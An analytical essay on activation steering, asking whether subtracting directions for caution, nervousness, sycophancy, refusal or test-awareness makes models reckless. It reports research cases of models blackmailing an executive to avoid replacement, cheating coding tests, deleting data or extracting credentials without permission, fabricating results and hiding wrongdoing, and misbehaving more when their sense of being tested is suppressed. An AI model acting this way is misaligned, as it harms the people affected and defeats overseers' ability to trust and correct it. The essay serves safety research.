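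Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. According to a critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata counts the two signs of a neuron's activation as separate "poles" and says that about 90% of poles have one main job. Counting this way makes sense only if a neuron's two signs can have different jobs.

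*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the token "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so "John" corresponds to −w. +w plays no role in this neuron, and John has no opposite that +w could represent.

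They also found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is reassuring for interpreting neurons, but it doesn't show whether w and −w are related, because a neuron can't add both at once.

A difference-in-means direction usually combines the outputs of many neurons. Its negative combines the negatives of those outputs, some of which may promote unrelated things, as in Steerling-8B. This extrapolates from single neurons, and the direction's negative could still be meaningful if the neurons' unrelated effects were small or cancelled out.

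### What symmetrical effects show

Some experiments find that reversing the sign of an edit reverses its effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and recorded how often the models complied with harmful requests. In general, if adding a vector increased compliance, subtracting it reduced compliance by a similar amount, and vice versa.

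This symmetry is weak evidence that subtraction produces the opposite trait. If a model's behavior changes smoothly with the size of an edit, any small enough edit is roughly symmetric, whatever its direction means, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. The edits in this study were as large as 1.5 times the difference in means, so smoothness alone may not explain the result. But the change in compliance with harmful requests was a side effect of these vectors. It depended mostly on how much each vector overlapped with the refusal direction, and it didn't always match the trait's name. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models less compliant. So if subtracting a sycophancy vector makes a model refuse more often, the model hasn't necessarily become contrarian.

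Large edits can also have effects that don't reverse. Any response to a dose α can be split into a part that changes sign with the dose and a part that doesn't. If f(α) is the change in behaviour, these are

reversing part = [f(α) − f(−α)]/2

non-reversing part = [f(α) + f(−α)]/2

We can calculate both parts from Kelkar and colleagues' control experiment. In Qwen, adding ten random vectors at a strength of 200 lowered the preference for the agreeing answer by 0.76 on average, and subtracting random vectors at the same strength lowered it by 1.10. The part of the effect that reverses with the sign is therefore 0.17, and the part that doesn't is −0.93. Pushing Qwen hard in almost any direction seems to make it less sycophantic, perhaps because the push disrupts whatever makes it agree.

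So someone who tests only subtraction could easily see sycophancy fall and conclude that they had moved the model towards the opposite of sycophancy, when a random vector would have caused much of the same drop. Gemma was less sensitive. Adding random vectors at the strength used for the critical roles produced an average change of −0.15.

### Inverted steering vectors

More surprisingly, a direction can detect a trait accurately but suppress it when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) call these directions inverted steering vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They looked for such vectors in the outputs of attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The concepts were refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

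One study computed the difference in means between examples with and without a concept for each attention head, and kept the vectors that separated the two groups well. It then tested more than 40 doses of each vector, discarding any that damaged the model's output. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the dose increased and rose when the vector was subtracted.

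The researchers found at least three inverted vectors for every combination of model and concept. Earlier studies had found that steering can have the wrong effect on a minority of inputs, but these vectors had the wrong effect on average. The researchers searched for such cases and selected the strongest, so the results show that inverted vectors exist in all three models but don't measure how common they are.

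A second experiment suggests inverted heads are common enough to affect steering. Inference-time intervention, a standard steering method, finds the heads that detect a concept best and pushes them all in the same direction. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for heads they judged inverted, which improved the results in 27 of 30 tests. Gemma's truthfulness score was 0.71 without editing. The original method left it at 0.71 when meant to increase it and raised it to 0.75 when meant to reduce it. With the corrected signs, the score was 0.82 when the method was meant to increase it and 0.65 when meant to reduce it.

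To decide which signs to reverse, they pushed one head and measured how later heads responded. Later heads that detect the concept registered more of it when the vector was normal and less when it was inverted, even before the model had written a word. This test correctly classified 81% of the 90 vectors they had selected.

Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of this response. One possibility is that some heads detect a concept and cause later layers to reduce it. Ahmad and colleagues found later units that oppose a signal in this way in their true-or-false task. Adding the direction would then trigger the reduction and leave the concept weaker than before, much as holding a match to a thermostat turns the heating off and leaves the room colder.

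The network still responds in opposite ways to adding and subtracting an inverted vector, but each effect is the reverse of the expected one. Subtracting a caution vector built from one of these heads would make the model more cautious, and subtracting more of it would make the problem worse. These results come from individual heads. People usually edit the running total, which combines many heads, so the inverted and normal effects may partly cancel.

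### Adding a trait and removing it

Arditi and colleagues kept only refusal directions that caused refusals when added and stopped them when deleted. Other directions can pass the first test but fail the second.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The refused requests included ones that were harmful, were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as human. In Gemma, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

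In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, adding the direction made the model refuse more than 90% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse. The model usually refused nearly as many harmless prompts too. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it was an AI.

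Deleting the directions worked much less well than adding them. On a test set covering all the categories, deleting one category's direction turned fewer than 25% of refusals into answers in 27 of the 33 combinations of category and model. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. The comparison somewhat favours adding, because the researchers could increase the amount they added until the model refused, whereas deletion has no adjustable strength.

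A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose two components contribute to refusal, and the network refuses whenever their sum exceeds 2. A harmless request has the values (0, 0) and a harmful one has (3, 3).

| Edit | Request before | Request after | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to the first component | (0, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 | Refuses |
| Add 5 to the second component | (0, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 | Refuses |
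| Delete the first component | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 | Refuses |
| Delete the direction halfway between them | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Subtract 5 from the first component | (3, 3) | (−2, 3) | 1 | Answers |

Either component is enough to cause a refusal, so adding either direction works, but deleting only one component leaves the other to cause refusals. The direction halfway between them captures both contributions, as Joad and colleagues' mixed direction may do. So a single direction can be enough to remove refusal, but only if it covers all the contributions.

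Wang and colleagues deleted between one and five directions at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and found a kind of refusal that this didn't remove. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. For refusals in general, adding three directions to Llama worked about as well as adding five, but deleting up to five was ineffective. In Qwen, deletion changed how often the model refused but also made its text less coherent.

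However, the two kinds of refusal differed in more than subject matter. Most tests of general refusal kept an instruction to refuse in the prompt, so it could still influence the model after the edit. The directions for general refusal also came from finished responses, while those for refusing harmful requests came from the requests alone. A direction that distinguishes finished refusals from finished answers may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

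In the last row of the simple model, subtracting 5 stops the refusal by pushing the first component to −2, well past its neutral value of 0, to cancel what remains in the second. The edit overshoots in activations, but the model only answers the request. Farrell and colleagues' large negative doses may have worked the same way on biology knowledge. If caution also has several sources, someone who edits only one direction may have to push it far past neutral just to make the model behave normally. The same dose could be far too large for a request where that direction was the only source of caution.

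## Does suppressing caution produce recklessness?

Suppose a developer subtracts a caution direction from a coding assistant, and the assistant then deletes a live database without asking. The deletion could have several causes, so it does not by itself show that the edit turned caution into recklessness.

The assistant may have lost its restraint and deleted the database because that was the quickest way to finish the task. A risk-seeking assistant, by contrast, would take dangerous steps even when they had no benefit. The edit may also have damaged the assistant so that it misread its instructions, in which case it should be making other mistakes too. Or the edit may have led it to a different plan, such as rebuilding the data from scratch, with deletion as the first step.

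Of these, only risk-seeking is the opposite of caution. Lost restraint can be just as dangerous, though, and it doesn't require overshoot. Resetting caution to its neutral value makes the assistant as cautious as it is during ordinary work, which may not be cautious enough when it is working on a live database.

### Telling the outcomes apart

The table shows what each outcome should look like in testing. Real edits may produce a mixture.

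| Outcome | Harmful acts as the dose grows | A risky option that gains nothing | A random vector of the same length | Unrelated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost restraint | Rise, then level off | Ignores it | Little effect | Unchanged |
| Risk-seeking | Keep rising past neutral | Takes it | Little effect | Unchanged |
| General damage | Rise or fall erratically | Takes it about as often as chance | Similar effect | Worse |
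| Different plan | One kind may fall as another rises | Depends on the plan | Little effect | Unchanged |

The random vector is a necessary control because a large push in any direction can change behaviour, as it did when random vectors made Qwen less sycophantic. Tests on unrelated tasks should include open-ended writing, since damage often doesn't show up in multiple-choice scores.

Comparing removal with negative steering along the same direction would also help separate the effect of lost restraint from the effect of overshooting. Suppose the component for nervousness averages 1 on ordinary text and 4 in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, where the unedited model blackmails someone 22% of the time. Resetting the component to 1 removes the extra nervousness. Subtracting 6 moves it to −2, as far below the ordinary level as it was above. If blackmail rises to 40% after either edit,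 losing the restraint explains the whole increase. If it rises to 25% after the reset and 40% after the subtraction, most of the increase comes from pushing the component below its ordinary level. Projecting the component to zero would make the comparison less clean than resetting it, because zero is already slightly below that level.

Even the second result wouldn't prove that the model seeks risk, since the extra push may only cancel caution that comes from other directions. The clearest evidence of risk-seeking would be a model that takes a dangerous option that offers no benefit.

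No study appears to have compared removing a caution or nervousness direction with inverting it and then measured risk-taking. Dang and Ngo came closest when they edited fear out of short stories at β = 1 and β = 3. They measured how much fear remained, but not whether boldness replaced it.

### How the emotion vectors were made

The most direct evidence on nervousness comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, summarised in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories in which characters felt each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.

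*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, gives the recipe in more detail. The stories must convey an emotion without naming it. For each story, the procedure averages the activations from the 50th token onwards. It then averages over all the stories for an emotion and subtracts the average over all 171 emotions:

emotion vector = average for that emotion − average for all emotions

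The last step is meant to remove differences of topic and style from the emotion vectors. It finds the directions that account for half of the variation among a set of emotionless dialogues and projects those directions out of the vectors.

The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user told Claude about taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the stated dose rose to life-threatening levels.

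Because of the subtraction, the negative of the "nervous" vector points from nervous stories towards the average of stories about the other 170 emotions, not towards unemotional text. It may point particularly towards a few of those emotions. In Gemma, the "disturbed" vector had a cosine of −0.80 with "smug" and −0.79 with "self-confident". If the vectors have length one, subtracting one unit of "disturbed" adds 0.79 units along "self-confident".

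Vectors centred in this way add up to zero, so some of the cosines between them must be negative. But with 171 vectors of equal length, centring alone requires an average cosine of only about −0.006, so the strong opposition between "disturbed" and "self-confident" must come from the stories. These figures are for "disturbed" in Gemma, not "nervous" in Claude, but they make it plausible that subtracting an anxious emotion adds confidence as well as removing anxiety.

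### Blackmail without nervousness

Anthropic tested the vectors in a scenario where the model acts as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of scenarios like this one, but the released version rarely does.

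| Edit | Effect on blackmail |
|---|---|
| Adding "desperate" | Increased |
| Adding "calm" | Decreased |
| Subtracting "calm" | Extreme responses, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" |
| Adding a moderate amount of "angry" | Increased |
| Adding a large amount of "angry" | The model exposed the affair to the whole company |
| Subtracting "nervous" | Increased |

The result for "nervous" looks most like recklessness. Anthropic suggests that the edit emboldened the model by removing its hesitation. The result fits lost restraint at least as well as risk-seeking, because the model's planned replacement gives it a reason to commit blackmail. Repeating the experiment without the planned replacement would help separate the two explanations. A model that had only lost its restraint would then have no motive to threaten anyone, while a risk-seeking model might do it anyway.

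The increase also shows that "calm" and "nervous" are not opposite directions, at least in their effect on blackmail. If they were, subtracting "nervous" would be the same edit as adding "calm", but subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail and adding "calm" reduced it. A developer who wants a less nervous model might therefore get opposite results from two edits that sound alike.

The "nervous" result has another possible explanation. The vectors represent the emotions of whichever character is relevant at that point in the text. For example, the "desperate" vector became active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. If the edit was applied while the model read the emails, it may have weakened the model's representation of the executive's fear as well as Alex's hesitation. Editing only the tokens of the reply would test this.

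Anger is the clearest case of the model changing its plan. With stronger steering, the model exposed the executive's affair instead of using it for blackmail. This gave up its leverage, which depended on the affair staying secret. A researcher who counted only blackmail would record an improvement, even though the exposure still harmed the executive.

Anthropic found similar effects in coding tasks that had no legitimate solution. In one task, the model had to sum a list of numbers faster than any correct general method allowed. It wrote a shortcut that passed the tests by exploiting a mathematical property the test cases shared, without solving the general problem. Adding the "desperate" direction made this kind of cheating more common, while adding the "calm" direction made it less common.

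Subtracting "calm" increased cheating too, and the text was full of outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased it by about as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning stayed composed and methodical. The tone of the output is therefore a poor guide to what an edit has done, and a monitor looking for agitated text would miss the composed cases.

### The replication in Gemma

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment with 100 trials in each of four conditions. It used one dose, applied at layer 40 of Gemma's 60.

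| Edit | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Subtracting "calm" | 91% |
| Adding "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Adding "calm" | 82% |

The order matches Anthropic's results, but *Gemotions* overstates the evidence when it presents the 9-point range as a demonstration that the vectors cause the changes. With 100 trials per condition, the difference between 91% and 82% has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below 0 to about 18 points. None of the edited conditions differs from the unedited model by more than chance could easily explain.

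*Gemotions* notes that the high starting rate limited the range. This can explain the small increases but not the small decrease, since adding "calm" lowered the rate by only 4 points when it could have fallen by 86. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison with Claude. Subtracting "calm" raised the log-odds of blackmail in Gemma by about 0.5, which would raise the rate of a model that started at 22% to only about 32%. Larger doses might have had a larger effect.

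The replication didn't test "nervous" or include a random vector, so it adds a little support for Anthropic's findings on calm and desperation but none for the finding that resembles recklessness.

### Caution and destructive actions

Anthropic tested a vector for "cautious" itself and reported the results in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model announced in April 2026. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, overwriting a colleague's work or changing a live database. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue it.

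Anthropic found that the model was less likely to do damage when it first paused to reason. Steering with personality vectors for "cautious", "perfectionist" and "analytical" made it pause more often and act destructively less often. Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" had the opposite effects, while "frustration" and "paranoia" had the same effects as "cautious".

These results don't show whether subtracting caution made the model more destructive than the unedited model. The published effect is the rate of destructive actions when a vector is added minus the rate when it is subtracted. Suppose the unedited rate is 30% and the difference is −20 points. Adding caution might have lowered the rate to 10% while subtracting it changed nothing. Or adding it might have changed nothing while subtracting it raised the rate to 50%, which would be a warning about suppressing caution.

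The difference cancels any disruption that is the same for both signs, so general damage is unlikely to explain why "cautious" and "peaceful" have opposite effects.

Unedited sessions provide better evidence about lost restraint. The researchers compared the model's activations shortly before destructive actions with those before harmless pauses for thought in otherwise similar sessions. Before the destructive actions, the vectors for rigour and negative emotions were less active and those for positive emotions more active. Nobody had pushed these activations beyond their normal range, so destructive behaviour evidently doesn't require an inverted caution direction. An ordinary drop in activation may be enough, although this comparison can't show that the drop caused the behaviour.

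The experiment couldn't detect risk-seeking, because every transcript came from a session where the model had a task and a destructive way to finish it. Detecting it would require including sessions where the destructive step served no purpose.

### Why calm helps in one case and harms in another

Steering toward "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more destructive. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once and negative ones push it to stop and think. Stopping to think helps when the risk is that the model will run a command too hastily. It might not help in the blackmail test, where the risk is that the model, playing an AI called Alex, will think of a way to avoid being replaced.

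Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may instead track situations, such as how few options the model has, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would pick up the situations whether or not they also captured emotions.

The "paranoia" and "perfectionist" vectors had the same effect on destructive actions, even though the first names an emotion and the second a personality trait. This makes sense if both vectors lead the model to treat its situation as one that calls for care. Peiris also points to an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during honest attempts and fell once the model settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as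 it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris interprets their rise as a sign that the model had found a way to finish.

People also feel satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right, so the episode is weaker evidence than it might seem. Peiris has a stronger argument that the method can't separate an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. The same objection applies to any caution direction built by comparing cautious text with ordinary text, because cautious text is mostly about dangerous things.

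The two accounts predict different side effects. If "nervous" represents an emotion that holds the model back, subtracting it should make the model bolder on all kinds of tasks. If it represents a situation that calls for care, subtracting it should make the model treat dangerous situations as routine but barely change its behavior on routine tasks. Testing the edited model on routine choices between a safe option and a gamble would help distinguish the two accounts.

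Peiris proposes another test, based on episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its own wrongdoing. In one, it widened a confidence interval so that an answer it had seen by accident wouldn't look suspicious. Anthropic reported sparse autoencoder features for these episodes but no emotion vectors. If features for concealment are strongly active while all the emotion vectors stay flat, something other than the emotions drives the behaviour, and a developer who edits only emotions will miss it.

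### When adding and subtracting both suppress an act

A direction for danger can also have effects that are neither reckless nor cautious. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A sparse autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active as it did so.

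Anthropic found that adding this feature strongly suppressed the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting it also suppressed the search, but in this case the model never considered reading the program's memory and went about the task by ordinary means. Both effects appeared at strengths well below those that made the model's output incoherent.

On this task, weakening the model's sense of danger made it safer rather than more reckless. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, so a small amount brings up the idea of the act, while a large amount also triggers a refusal.

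In a simple model, the pull towards the act equals x, the strength of the feature. When x is above 2, disapproval subtracts 3(x − 2) from that pull.

| Feature strength x | Pull | Disapproval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

If the unedited model starts at 2, where the total is highest, either adding or subtracting makes the act less likely. If it starts at 3, subtracting a little makes the act more likely, and subtracting a lot makes it less likely again. In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate additions increased the unwanted act before larger ones caused refusals. Testing such a direction at only one strength, or with only one sign, could therefore be misleading.

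A model can also recognise danger without being held back by it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its activations indicate that it recognises these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. A developer could delete such a model's representation of danger without making it less cautious, because that representation wasn't restraining it.

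### Suppressing the belief of being tested

A model may also behave well because it represents its situation as a test. Anthropic has tried to suppress this representation in several models to find out how they would act if they treated the situation as real. These experiments use negative steering against a possible source of restraint, and they include controls that the emotion experiments in Gemma lacked.

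For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers computed four vectors from pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described it as simply having a conversation. Control vectors came from pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of a middle-layer activation, which was roughly the largest size that didn't produce strange output.

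Subtracting the vector for testing versus conversation moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Anthropic found the largest increases in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it. Blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime and sycophancy stayed near zero. Scores on two tests of practical biology knowledge didn't change significantly.

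Suppressing caution seems to have reduced the model's restraint more than it made the model seek risk. The edited model became more willing to go along with harm that someone else proposed, but it rarely started any. Small increases in power-seeking and unprompted deception don't fully fit this interpretation. The control vectors and biology scores make general damage to the model less likely, although the biology scores can't rule out subtler damage to its writing.

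The near-zero blackmail rate is weaker evidence than it appears. The edit almost eliminated statements that the situation was a test, but another method of reading the activations still found fairly high rates of unstated awareness in the blackmail scenarios. The model may have behaved well because it still believed it was being tested. Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether a conversation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the edit would make it harder for the model to recognise misuse, and the extra cooperation would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes it is unobserved.

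For Mythos Preview, Anthropic subtracted three vectors representing being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Cooperation with misuse again rose most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The edited model still misbehaved less than unedited Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Deception rose somewhat more in the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary that quotes from the system card, Anthropic still considered the effect modest. But the edited model did more than cooperate with someone else's plan. It fabricated data, claimed to be human, and in one case inserted fake security flaws into code after failing to find real ones. Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's honesty may depend on circumstances that resemble a test.

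Inserting fake flaws could be reckless, or it could be a way to appear successful once honesty no longer ruled it out, which would require only a loss of restraint. None of these experiments compared subtracting the vector with resetting it to its level in real use, so they can't show how much of the change came from removing the belief of being tested and how much came from pushing past that point.

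### Sycophancy, hedging and refusal

An edit against sycophancy overcorrects if the model starts to contradict users who are right. This can happen even if the edit adds no contrarianism. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of agreeing with each true claim a user makes and a 60% chance of agreeing with each false one, and an edit lowers the log-odds of agreeing by 2 for every claim. The model would then agree with about 17% of the false claims, but with only about 72% of the true ones.

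| Claim | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 95% | 72% |
| False | 60% | 17% |

After the edit, the model disputes 28% of true claims, up from 5%. A test that used only false claims would omit this and show a great improvement. The edit made the model less agreeable but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A good edit would lower agreement with false claims and leave agreement with true ones almost unchanged, so a test needs both true and false claims.

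Kelkar and colleagues found no contrarianism in Qwen, but their check included only eight true claims. A model that contradicted 30% of true claims would still have about a 6% chance of contradicting none of the eight. They tested only steering vectors, and no study seems to have compared removing a sycophancy direction with inverting it by counting how often the model contradicts users who are right.

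Whether removing hedges makes a model overconfident depends on how often its answers are correct. If a model says "probably" before answers that are correct 99% of the time, deleting the word makes its stated confidence more accurate, but if those answers are correct only 60% of the time, the same edit makes it overconfident. No single neutral value of a hedging direction suits both cases, so even resetting the direction exactly to neutral could produce overconfidence. Researchers can check for this by grouping questions by how often the unedited model answers them correctly, then comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy in each group before and after the edit.

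Testing whether an edit overcorrects a model's hedging requires questions with known answers. Mythos Preview expressed great uncertainty about its own moral status in every automated interview Anthropic conducted about its circumstances, and Anthropic described some of its hedging as seeming performative. But nobody knows the right answer, so there would be no way to tell whether an edit that made the model sound surer was an improvement or an overcorrection. Even for questions with known answers, there seems to be no published comparison of removing a hedging direction with inverting it.

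Refusal is better studied. When Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction, the models complied with harmful requests. This shows lost restraint, because the user supplied the harmful goal. Rocchetti and Ferrara compared projection with reflection, but they measured whether the models still refused. That measure can't distinguish a model that has lost its restraint from one that actively promotes harm, since both would answer a request for a bomb recipe. To distinguish them, researchers would have to give the projected and reflected models harmless requests, such as how to unblock a sink, and check whether the reflected model adds dangerous advice that the user didn't request.

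## Edits designed to stop before overshooting

The affine correction, MidSteer's one-way map and SPLINCE improve on plain projection, but each applies one formula to every activation, whether or not the trait is present. Other designs edit only the activations that need it, adjust the edit from layer to layer, or apply it during training, and each addresses a different cause of overshoot.

### Limits on the component

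Subtraction overshoots partly because it moves activations that were already normal. Activation capping edits a component only when it passes a limit τ, and moves it exactly to that limit:

h' = h − max(h·v − τ, 0)v

On the number line, inputs without the trait average 2 and inputs with it average 6. Suppose ordinary inputs rarely exceed 3, so the limit is 3.

| Input at | Capping at 3 | Reset to the trait-free mean | Subtracting 4 |
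|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The cap preserves the harmless variation that the reset erases, and it never pushes an input below the limit. But every input that shows the trait strongly ends up at the top of the normal range, so some of the trait may remain.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced capping to keep chat models in their default assistant persona. Their axis runs from activations typical of role-play, at the low end, to those typical of this persona. They wanted to prevent low values, so they set a minimum instead of a maximum. They tried several limits and ranges of layers, and the best setting capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character,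 without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They appear to have chosen the setting using these same tests, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should.

Their cap was also stricter than the edge of the normal range. It was close to the average for the model's ordinary answers, so it changes about half of them if they are spread evenly around that average. It still can't push an activation past the average at the layer where it acts.

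Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, the unedited Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about AI sentience, while the capped model hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, the capped model still comforted an isolated user but also suggested contact with other people. An edit that overshot might have made the model cold or unwilling to talk, but the capped model showed no sign of either in these few examples.

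The cap may have side effects that the four tests would not detect. Asking for a distinctive authorial voice also moves the model away from its default persona, so capping could make its creative writing blander. Distance from that persona is a crude measure of danger. The roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

The normal range also depends on the text used to measure it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. In every language except English, the average ordinary answer fell below the limit calibrated on English. A cap using that limit would therefore keep correcting ordinary conversations in the other 30 languages, with the largest corrections in the languages with the least online text. Yoo et al. measured only activations,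 so the effect on the answers is unknown.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, directly compared capping with subtraction. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, along with the original, solvable versions. They defined the direction by contrasting reasoning in which the model decided to cheat with reasoning in which it declined. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

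| Edit | Cheated | Submitted honest work | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Capping at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Capping at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Capping at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Subtracting 2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Subtracting 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Subtracting 8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |

The last column is a check for overshoot, because a model steered too far away from cheating might give up on problems it could solve. The differences there are small enough to be due to chance. Capping should do less harm in principle, since it edits fewer tokens and usually changes them less, but this experiment shows no clear advantage. The amounts subtracted may have been too small to do much harm.

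Written rules against cheating did about as well, reducing it to 2%. But one sentence in the user's message telling the model to ignore such rules undid most of that improvement.

### Gates

A gate decides whether to edit something at all. Madsen and colleagues needed one for Steerling-8B because suppressing its publishing concept promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". Their gate suppresses the tokens that a concept promotes and leaves the others alone. If one unit of the concept adds a to a token's score, suppressing n units gives

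new score = old score − n·max(a, 0)

In the earlier example, suppressing five units with the gate still lowers the score of "publisher" by 15 but no longer raises the score of "problem". Other words still become more probable as "publisher" becomes less probable, but "problem" gains no advantage over other words whose scores are unchanged.

This gate depends on Steerling-8B's unusual design, which makes each concept's effect on every token's score exact. The design required building a library of more than 33,000 concepts and training the model to use it. In an ordinary model, an edit usually passes through many more layers before reaching the output.

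Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, developed gates for ordinary models that work token by token. They train a linear classifier to separate activations from good and bad answers, then edit only the tokens on the bad side of its dividing plane. They tested two rules. With the unwanted trait at the high end of the line, and m marking the dividing plane, the rules for a component c above m are:

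- **Target rule:** c' = μ − sσ
- **Mirror rule:** c' = c − 2s(c − m)

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the good group, and s is the strength. The mirror rule reflects only the unwanted side about the midpoint, with an adjustable strength.

These rules avoid moving ordinary tokens, but they can overshoot badly on the tokens they edit. Suppose μ is 2, m is 4 and σ is 0.5. At the strengths that worked best for honesty, 36 for the target rule and 4 for the mirror rule, the target rule moves a token from 6 to −16, and the mirror rule moves it to −10. The rules differ most near the plane, where the target rule moves a token from 4.1 to −16 and the mirror rule moves it only to 3.3.

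In the main tests, a malicious prompt told the model to hide its own mistakes or to dismiss a distressed user. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama-3.3-70B. "Fixed addition" means adding the same vector to every token. The unedited model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion with malicious prompts, and 93 and 81 with benign ones. Its MMLU score was 82.2.

| Edit | Honesty | MMLU with honesty edit | Compassion | MMLU with compassion edit |
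|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target rule | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

None of the edits made the model more compassionate than it was with a benign prompt, although the compassion scale left room for that. A large overshoot in activations therefore didn't cause overshoot in behaviour here. One reason may be that the malicious prompt was still pushing the model towards less compassion.

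On the MMLU questions, which came without a malicious prompt, the target rule did the most damage when used for honesty. Activations for ordinary text lay near the honesty boundary or on its dishonest side, so the gate kept editing harmless tokens. Herbster and colleagues had trained the classifier on honest and dishonest accounts of a mistake, not on text like multiple-choice questions. The mirror rule did less damage, as expected if most of these tokens were close to the boundary, but it also restored less honesty.

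Gating helped most in long conversations. Over ten turns of emotional support, fixed addition made the model increasingly repetitive, while the mirror rule did not. The gates added no measurable delay.

An honesty edit can also go too far by suppressing legitimate deception. In Among Us, a game where impostors must lie to the other players, the target rule cut the impostors' win rate from 51% to 5%. Herbster and colleagues count this as a success, but a user who wanted a competent opponent would consider it an overcorrection.

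### Feedback across layers

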